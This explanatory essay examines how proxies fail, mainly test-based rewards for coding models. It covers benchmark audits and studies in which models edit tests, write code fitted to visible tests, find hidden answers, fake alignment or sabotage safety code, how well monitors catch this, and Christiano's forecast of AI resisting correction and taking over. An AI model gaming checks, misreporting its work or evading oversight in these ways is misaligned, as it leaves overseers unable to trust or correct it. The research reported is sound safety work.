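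## Passing tests as a stand-in for working software

A rater may approve a program because she missed a bug that running it would have exposed. Developers can instead reward a model only if its program passes a set of tests. But a test covers only what its writer thought of, and it may fail a program over details that don't matter.

### How a test becomes a reward

A software test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that detects prime numbers, one test might check that it returns "true" for 7. In training, a model reads a task description and writes code, and then the tests run. In the simplest version, the model earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

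Larger tasks often come from the history of real projects. Someone reports a problem, called an issue, and a programmer submits a change to the code, called a patch, usually with tests. The project's maintainers review the patch and merge it if they are satisfied. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, builds its tasks from these records. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model is given the issue and the old code but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others check that the fix hasn't broken anything that used to work.

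Rewarding code for passing tests seemed to avoid both weaknesses of RLHF, because a persuasive wrong answer still fails and the tests can score any code without a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that people often assume such rewards are robust because they are objective, but argues that objectivity does not make them robust, because they are too narrow.

More tests catch more accidental mistakes. A faulty program that gives the right result for 99 per cent of inputs has a 90 per cent chance of passing 10 randomly chosen tests, a 37 per cent chance of passing 100, and less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 500. But a program written to recognise those particular tests could pass all 500 and fail on everything else. Such tests also can't show whether another programmer could understand the code and change it safely, or whether it meets unwritten requirements.

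### Patches that pass but aren't ready to merge

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, compared test results with full reviews of the code in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

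| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about the problem in the first row, which they were meant to detect. The other problems were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

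Four patches is a small sample, and METR's staff didn't maintain either project. In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, an improved version of the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

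The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. If they accepted a model's patches for 34 per cent of issues, its adjusted score would be 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

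Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, but rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't do their main job. Claude 4.5 Sonnet later improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

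METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

The comparison disadvantaged the models by giving them a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The comparison also favored the models, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which METR's earlier review had counted as a fault in nearly every patch. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

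### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail a correct program. SWE-bench Verified was meant to prevent this. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent:

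- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test looked for a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for something that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single issue, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
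- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4 per cent applies to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could solve any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score had reached 80.9 per cent, so there was little room left to measure progress.

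METR seems to have found far fewer errors of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR checked whether particular rejected patches were good, while OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a good patch. Even a badly designed test may be right to reject a particular patch. OpenAI also chose harder problems.

Flawed tests can also reward memorization. SWE-bench problems are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

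OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

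Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By either count of broken tasks, less than 73 per cent of the benchmark was sound, so the best model must have passed some broken tasks. The broken tasks it passed made up at least 8 per cent of the benchmark by the agents' count and 14 per cent by the engineers'. The score doesn't show whether it passed them because of weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

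A faulty test makes a benchmark score less accurate, and when it is used in training, it also changes the model. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task whose tests require a function name that the task description doesn't give. If 40 attempts solve the problem but only one happens to use that name, training reinforces that one and treats the other 39 as failures.

### How often models game the tests

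A model can also pass by exploiting the tests instead of doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. Such passes are hard to count because they look the same as legitimate ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests so that they contradicted the task. For example, a task might ask for a function that detects prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the task description and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant the model had broken its instructions.

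ImpossibleBench altered the tests in two coding benchmarks. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with one expected result changed in each, and 54 per cent when each task instead had an added test that contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9 per cent of tasks with one expected result changed. Some models altered the tests despite the instructions, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest.

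More capable models generally cheated more often, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, because the altered tasks had no honest way to pass. But OpenAI's audits found a similar problem in many real tasks, whose tests would reject a correct solution.

METR reports a much lower rate from its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where most tasks did have an honest solution. An AI monitor examined 385 attempts and flagged 27 as possible cheating. METR's staff confirmed 14, or about 4 per cent of all attempts. The monitor had caught 95 per cent of known examples from other models, so it probably missed few similar cases, though it may have missed new kinds of cheating. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the short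 problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some attempts, the model found information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect these rates.

### One model, three time horizons

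METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model tasks that people have timed, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To calculate the horizon, METR has to decide what to do with attempts in which the model cheated.

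| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 2 hours 45 minutes | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | not reported | 71 hours |
| Count as success | about 3 hours 48 minutes | over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as success raised the estimate for the earlier model by about 40 per cent, well within its margin of error, but made the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol at least 24 times as long.

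METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that version ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper figure is more than five years of full-time work.

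METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Those scores could have similar problems if the model also cheated on those benchmarks. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

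METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far less misconduct, since training might have taught the model to avoid detection.

Test scores can also influence what agents do outside the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR reported the following month that their main motive seemed to be finding out how an evaluation's scorer worked.

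### From gaming tests to other misconduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking in coding tasks leads to problems beyond code. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

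The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat could have concluded that the training had worked.

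Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes. The second was to use more varied situations in the safety training. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the behaviour spread much less to other situations. The researchers think that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with misconduct in general, and that permission breaks this association. The third remedy limits the wider harm but does not make test results a better measure of working software.

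The researchers supplied information about cheating and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that the spread can happen but not how often it does in normal training. But the experiment used real training tasks, so it is more relevant than one with invented tasks.

### How much better tests would fix

There is good evidence that developers can prevent much of the cheating by changing how they run tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests as a guide. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the original tasks. This restriction worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code to fit the tests they could see.

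Models also cheated less when they had clearer instructions or a way to ask for help. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When also told to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting models end the task and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

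These results concern models from 2025 that the researchers tested but didn't train. A model trained for a long time against hidden tests might learn how to find out what they contain, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this in some of METR's tasks. Hiding the tests also doesn't make them more complete. In METR's 2025 study, the agent never saw the tests, and METR confirmed that it hadn't written code to fit them, but its passing patches still weren't ready to merge.

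Developers can easily automate some of the missing checks, such as checking formatting and measuring how much of the code a patch's own tests cover. It is harder to automatically check whether documentation is clear or whether a design will be easy to change later. METR suggests that AI graders might provide a useful reward for these qualities, though a model could learn to exploit the graders' mistakes.

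Better tests also take a lot of work. Three engineers had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and the audit still found many faulty ones. The two audits covered 424 tasks in depth and took more than 2,200 reviews by engineers. At five reviews per task, checking the 10,000 tasks in the hypothetical training budget would take 50,000 reviews.

AI can do part of this checking, and OpenAI says better models have made faults in tests easier to find. But in the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI-assisted review was less likely than the engineers to notice tests that let incomplete work pass. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1 per cent for the AI-assisted review.

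## Paul Christiano's forecast about measurable goals

Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper on backflips, posted *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. It is a forecast of what could happen if AI became much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than at pursuing other goals. For example, a developer can write more tests for a piece of software, but nobody can write a test for whether a society is heading somewhere its members would want.

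The forecast has two parts. Part I is about proxies and describes AI systems that may do exactly what their developers reward. Part II is about AI systems that learn to seek influence for its own sake. Both parts describe a world that has failed to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want.

### The argument

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would persuade him. Neither method helps Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because success at that can't be measured quickly. Christiano gives five pairs of goals in which one is easy to measure and the other is not.

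| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

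The argument goes from these pairs to a catastrophe in five steps:

1. Some goals are much easier to measure than others, at least over short periods.
2. Trial and error works only on goals that people can measure. To pursue the others, people have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.
3. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, because a computer can search through many more strategies than a person can. It adds less to people's understanding.
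4. Institutions already favour measurable goals, and the new tools strengthen that tendency. What happens in society depends more and more on optimisation for measures, and less on what people intend.
5. People correct the measures when they go wrong, until the whole system becomes too complicated for them to follow. They then lose the ability to change its course.

An invented example shows how the third step could widen the gap even while both goals improve. Suppose the persuasiveness of campaign messages follows a bell curve, and persuasive messages tend to be slightly more informative, with a correlation of 0.3. The best of 10 messages is on average about 1.5 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical one, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Choosing from a million messages instead of 10 then raises the informativeness of the chosen message from about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations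 above average. Voters learn more, but the gap between persuasiveness and informativeness grows from 1.1 to 3.4 standard deviations. If the correlation doesn't hold among the most persuasive messages, voters could learn less.

Christiano expects something similar across a whole economy. Companies would use profit to measure how well they serve customers, and eventually much of that profit would come from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would try to use their wealth to affect the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. People really would get richer for a while, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

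### How the patches could fail

In one of Christiano's examples, the police reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Eventually they do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. He describes the end of this process more fully than the middle, which other people's examples help to fill in.

In a comment on the forecast, Donald Hobson imagines an AI system that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer. People would quickly notice this, and the police could fix it by limiting the form's length. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests a subtler strategy of giving better protection to people who don't file complaints. The police could fix that too, perhaps by checking response times and surveying residents about how safe they feel. The system would then benefit from keeping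 news of burglaries from the people surveyed.

Hobson sees the need for so many patches as a reason for optimism. A system that learns by trial and error would have to fail in public several times before it found a method nobody noticed, and each failure would make people more reluctant to use it.

Christiano agrees that patches would work for a while. The trouble starts when there are too many strategies for any person to follow, so that finding patches also takes trial and error. Suppose the police force uses a second AI system to propose patches and keeps those that lead to fewer scandals over the next two years. It would keep a patch that stops the deception, but also one that hides it for more than two years. The force would then be choosing patches by a measurable result, the same kind of target that caused the problem.

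In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why sensible people might carry on like this. He compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. If the employee fakes some figures to look good this week, the employer finds out next week and starts judging the work by the month. The employee can still do a lot of useful work, and lengthening the review period fixes every problem the employer has seen so far. The remaining risk is a deception that outlasts any review period, or one that leaves the employer unable to give a bad review. Nobody would have seen such a failure, so it would be hard to persuade people to give up valuable systems because of it.

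This leaves out one safeguard, which is that an evaluation too slow to train on can still serve as a check. Thousands of specialists could spend years studying the effects of a single important system. Developers would select for systems that pass, which makes the evaluation a target of a sort, but a three-year study allows very few rounds of selection, so the pressure to fool it would be much weaker than the pressure on a training reward. The safeguard fails if systems trained on short reviews learn to aim for good reviews in general, including ones they have never faced. Whether training generalises this way is an open question, and the forecast depends heavily on the answer.

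Clarke offers CompStat as a human precedent. He cites a podcast's claim that New York's reported crime fell by 80 per cent in a period when officers thought the true fall was about 40 per cent. I give that claim little weight, since Zimring's comparison with health and insurance records supports most of the city's long decline in crime. A better lesson from CompStat is that people caught the manipulation. Clarke thinks manipulation would be harder to catch with machine-learning systems because they are difficult to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that an AI system is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing people one at a time needn't make an institution more opaque. But another commenter pointed out that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook showed someone a post, partly because you can ask the editor.

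### Five ways to get stuck

A bad measure does lasting damage only if people can't replace it later. Clarke sets out five things that could stop them:

- **Competition.** Each company or government gains in the short term by using the systems, even if everyone would be better off with fewer of them.
- **Lobbying.** People who profit from the systems oppose regulation.
- **Ambiguity.** The measures look excellent because the systems are optimising them, while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
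- **Dependence.** Society can't run without the systems, and people no longer learn the skills needed to replace them.
- **Resistance.** The systems act against attempts to change their goals, because a change would lower their scores.

Shah thought the last two explained most of the risk of getting stuck. He also liked Clarke's comparison with the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars of the time. Trade also made Māori richer at first. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

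Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and leaves the search for counterexamples to future work. The British also had their own aims from the start, so the comparison fits Christiano's Part II at least as well as it fits a system that only optimizes a bad measure.

### Vinegar and other precedents

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a fast method for linear programming, which finds the best value of a formula within fixed limits. He used it to plan his own diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. A few attempts later he gave up and chose a diet by common sense.

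Sceptics of the forecast see this as the normal history of a new tool. People try it on everything, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. The sceptics argue that people still care about love and justice even though computers have been optimising measurable quantities for decades.

This precedent is reassuring about tools that give advice, but much less so about systems that act by themselves. Dantzig could read the menu before eating anything, but a system that acts by itself may do harm before anyone checks its plan. Its mistakes may also be less obvious than a menu with far too much vinegar. Clarke takes the forecast to assume that AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, which was never true of linear programming.

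Another objection in 2019 was that a gradual catastrophe should already have left some sign, since companies were using so much machine learning. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the signs were everywhere and that the problem was older than machine learning. Others pointed to social media feeds, which did promote posts that users said they didn't want. But YouTube and Facebook also changed their measures after noticing problems. This is consistent with Christiano's forecast, because he expected early patches to work. The forecast is therefore hard to test in time to be useful, since we can't infer from either the harm or the repairs whether the later stages will follow.

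Machine learning has other limits besides its dependence on what is easy to measure. Systems have also done better where data are plentiful, and they have struggled to learn what causes what. One argument for giving measurement more weight is that these other limits should shrink as the technology improves, while a more capable system still learns from whatever score its developers give it. I find this mostly convincing, but the limits overlap. For example, economists have at most a few hundred yearly figures for a country's output, so a system that advises on growth has little to learn from even though output is easy to measure.

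### Whether smarter systems would escape the problem

In the comments on Christiano's forecast, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations have always optimised what is easy to measure. He saw the difficulty of pursuing harder-to-measure goals as a limitation of current machine learning, and expected a generally intelligent system to be able to pursue them too. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this limitation, but said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He said machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, or doing whatever a model predicts will work, and that getting past this would in some sense require solving alignment.

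Christiano and Baumann disagree less than they seem to. A capable system may well understand what a good life is, even if it was rewarded only for raising people's reported life satisfaction. Baumann's objection succeeds if developers find a way to make the system act on that understanding.

Shah suggested, more hopefully, that people might use AI to improve their own reasoning. Part I seems to assume that human judgement stays as weak as it is now while the systems people have to judge keep improving. Carl Shulman similarly expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation of users for clicks.

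This could work where people can check the help they get. A proof, or a bug report with a program that triggers the bug, is useful even if it comes from a system they don't trust. Advice about which policy is wise is much harder to check, and a system trained on approval may give advice that merely sounds wise. This is the difference in Christiano's first pair, between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. So the strength of the objection depends on how much of good judgement people can break into pieces they can check.

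### How soon it would become a takeover

Shulman mainly criticized the forecast for misleading readers about the eventual outcome. A Vox article about it had given the impression that machines would make humans irrelevant without seizing control by force. Shulman thought that badly aligned systems would eventually control military power, and that a world halfway between success and disaster would be unstable.

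Christiano largely agreed about the ending. He expected robots to take over soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year, because technology would be changing very fast by then. He called Part I misleading on this point, especially its last sentence, which looks ahead to humans spreading through the stars. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought the last chances to prevent the disaster would come then.

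Christiano did not expect the systems in Part I to begin by killing people. He thought developers could prevent obvious violence by rewarding actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. He expected the videos to still look fine when things had gone badly wrong. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had earlier warned that a system could tamper with the camera, much as the robot hand moved in front of the object it was meant to grasp. Christiano answered that a plan to tamper with sensors would usually leave hints along the way, and that a weaker AI could spot them and lower the reward, at least for a long time.

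In the same exchange he said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Part I describes a likely kind of failure if alignment fails. He told Filan in 2021 that he thought the risk of misaligned AI made the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, a figure that already allowed for the chance that things go well.

Christiano later connected the two parts of his forecast. In a clarification that another commenter quotes, he described the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered the main way the problem would become permanent. Bad measures could still do great harm by themselves, but by his account the permanent loss of control depends mostly on systems that resist correction.

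### Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

The third step of the argument implies that AI should improve faster at work that a program can check than at work that needs judgement. The most dramatic improvement at checkable work has been in mathematics. The table shows scores on Tier 4, the hardest set in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems. The first and last scores, 14 months apart, come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

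| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Some of the rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, which Digital Applied reports raised scores across the board. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to explain the progress, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't. The improvement is still very large after allowing generously for both the corrections and OpenAI's access.

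In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

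The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and didn't spend more than half of the model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

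Kirgis and colleagues contrast this with several projects in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster. This comparison is closer than the one with mathematics because both kinds of work belong to the same field. Together, the results are what we would expect from the forecast.

These results are still weak evidence for the forecast. FrontierMath shows a trend, but the two rejected papers show performance at only one point in time. Nobody had set earlier models the same questions, so the agents could have improved a great deal in the previous year and still fallen short of a top conference's standard. More generally, progress on goals that nobody measures goes unrecorded, so even if AI were improving equally fast at everything, the published scores would show rapid progress on checkable work and very little on the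 rest.

The reason for the gap is also uncertain. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so the agents may have failed because the projects were long rather than because the results were hard to score. Some of the agents' mistakes, such as breaking limits on the paper's length and ignoring instructions about how long to spend exploring, were easy to measure, so developers could train against them. Poor judgement about whether a question has been properly answered fits the forecast better. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues considered the quality unambiguously poor. Both models were also older than GPT-6 Astra, which produced the final score in mathematics.

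Experts took days to grade each paper, so the study covered only two. The first premise of Christiano's argument is that open-ended work takes a lot of effort to judge, and here that effort also limits how well anyone can test the rest of the argument. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with more papers and newer models, which would begin to show how fast AI is improving at this kind of research.

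## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the six cases began with a reasonable choice of proxy.

| Intended outcome | Proxy | Why people chose it | How the two came apart | Who noticed, and by what measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less crime | Reported crime | Police already had the records | Victims reported unequally, patrols found more crime where they went, and commanders downgraded offences | Researchers, from surveys of victims and drug use; investigators in New York | Los Angeles and Kent dropped PredPol |
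| Extra care for the sickest patients | Next year's medical spending | Insurers had a claim for every bill | Patients with less access to care had lower bills | Outside researchers, by counting chronic conditions | Researchers and the manufacturer tested a label that included health |
| Feeds that users value | Clicks, watch time and reactions | Sites record billions of them for free | People responded to posts they didn't want more of | Facebook's data scientists, by tracking misinformation; outside researchers, by asking users | YouTube added star ratings, and Facebook stopped counting anger |
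| Helpful chatbot answers | Thumbs-up ratings | Users supply them as they chat | An update flattered people | Expert testers, by feel; OpenAI, from users' feedback after launch | OpenAI restored the old version |
| Correct answers | Raters' choices, and a model that predicts them | Raters can't judge every answer | Evaluators approved more wrong answers | Researchers, from answers they had already checked | Other researchers restored missing text, and accuracy rose |
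| Software that is ready to use | Passing tests | A program can run them at once | Code passed that wasn't fit to merge, and some models gamed the tests | METR, from reviews by maintainers | Researchers hid the tests or made them read-only |

A slower or more expensive measure than the proxy revealed most of these gaps. The medical case is an exception, because the diagnoses were already in the patients' records.

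### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

In *regressional* failure, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score. For example, selecting the patients with the highest predicted medical bills partly selects those who find it easiest to see a doctor. Manheim and Garrabrant think any inexact measure will fail this way to some extent.

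*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches scores far outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. An instrument that measures wind accurately in a breeze may read too low in a hurricane. A reward model fails in this way when it keeps giving longer answers higher scores after they have become too long to be useful.

*Causal* failure comes from what someone does in response to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. Predictive policing had a similar problem, because patrols went to the places that appeared in the records and then added new records there.

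*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with its own goals. One version is called the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. New York's precinct commanders are another example, since their superiors rewarded lower crime figures and some precincts produced them by downgrading offences. Political parties also reportedly wrote angrier posts because Facebook's ranking favoured such posts.

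A case can belong to more than one kind. When a language model writes code that recognises the tests, the failure is extremal if we think of training as a search that has reached strange programs, and adversarial if we think of the model as an agent trying to get round the tests. The classification makes little difference to the developer, who has to fix the tests either way.

### Wrong from the first label, or wrong under pressure

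A cost predictor that was worse at raising its score would still have underestimated the needs of patients like Ruth, who went without care, because their bills understated those needs before training began. A weaker hot-spot model in Bogotá would also have had an error from its data, which included only crimes that victims chose to report.

The downgraded offences in New York are different because commanders had much less reason to downgrade a robbery before anyone questioned them about the monthly figures. Similarly, a reward model's errors matter little until a developer selects strongly for high scores.

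The other three cases had both problems. Software tests leave out documentation and design from the start, and an agent that never saw the tests still produced patches that passed without being ready to merge. Models that write code to fit the tests then widen the gap between passing and being ready to merge. Users already liked agreement before any chatbot was trained on their ratings, but training made the chatbot agree more. Facebook's weights favoured some posts that people didn't value, and writers may then have adapted their posts to the weights.

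### When a proxy has to fail

Suppose someone has ten units of effort to divide between two goods, only one of which is measured. The value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the effort spent on each good, so each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the last.

| Effort on the measured good | Effort on the unmeasured good | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
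| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If effort starts out split 2 to 8 between a measured good and an unmeasured one, optimising the measured good improves the overall result at first. The gain is gone by the time the split reaches 8 to 2. At 10 to 0, the result is much worse than at the start, although the proxy is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this problem. A person values several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to improve a feature the objective includes.

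The loss in the table stops at 3.16 because effort can't fall below zero. For the loss to have no limit, two conditions must hold:

- Pushing any feature far enough makes the world either impossible or worse. This is true, for example, if each feature brings less and less value for the resources it uses, the costs and values of the features simply add up, and a further unit of a feature never becomes almost free.
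- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Pollution can keep getting worse long after it has cancelled out the benefits of a factory.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the world's value below any level you name, however it searches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start, whichever two of these the objective includes. The model fits a feed because attention is limited, so time spent on one post leaves less for others. It does not fit the medical case, because the algorithm did not sacrifice patients' health to raise their bills. Software fits partly. A programmer with a deadline may skip the documentation to get the tests to pass, but the improvement between Claude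 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

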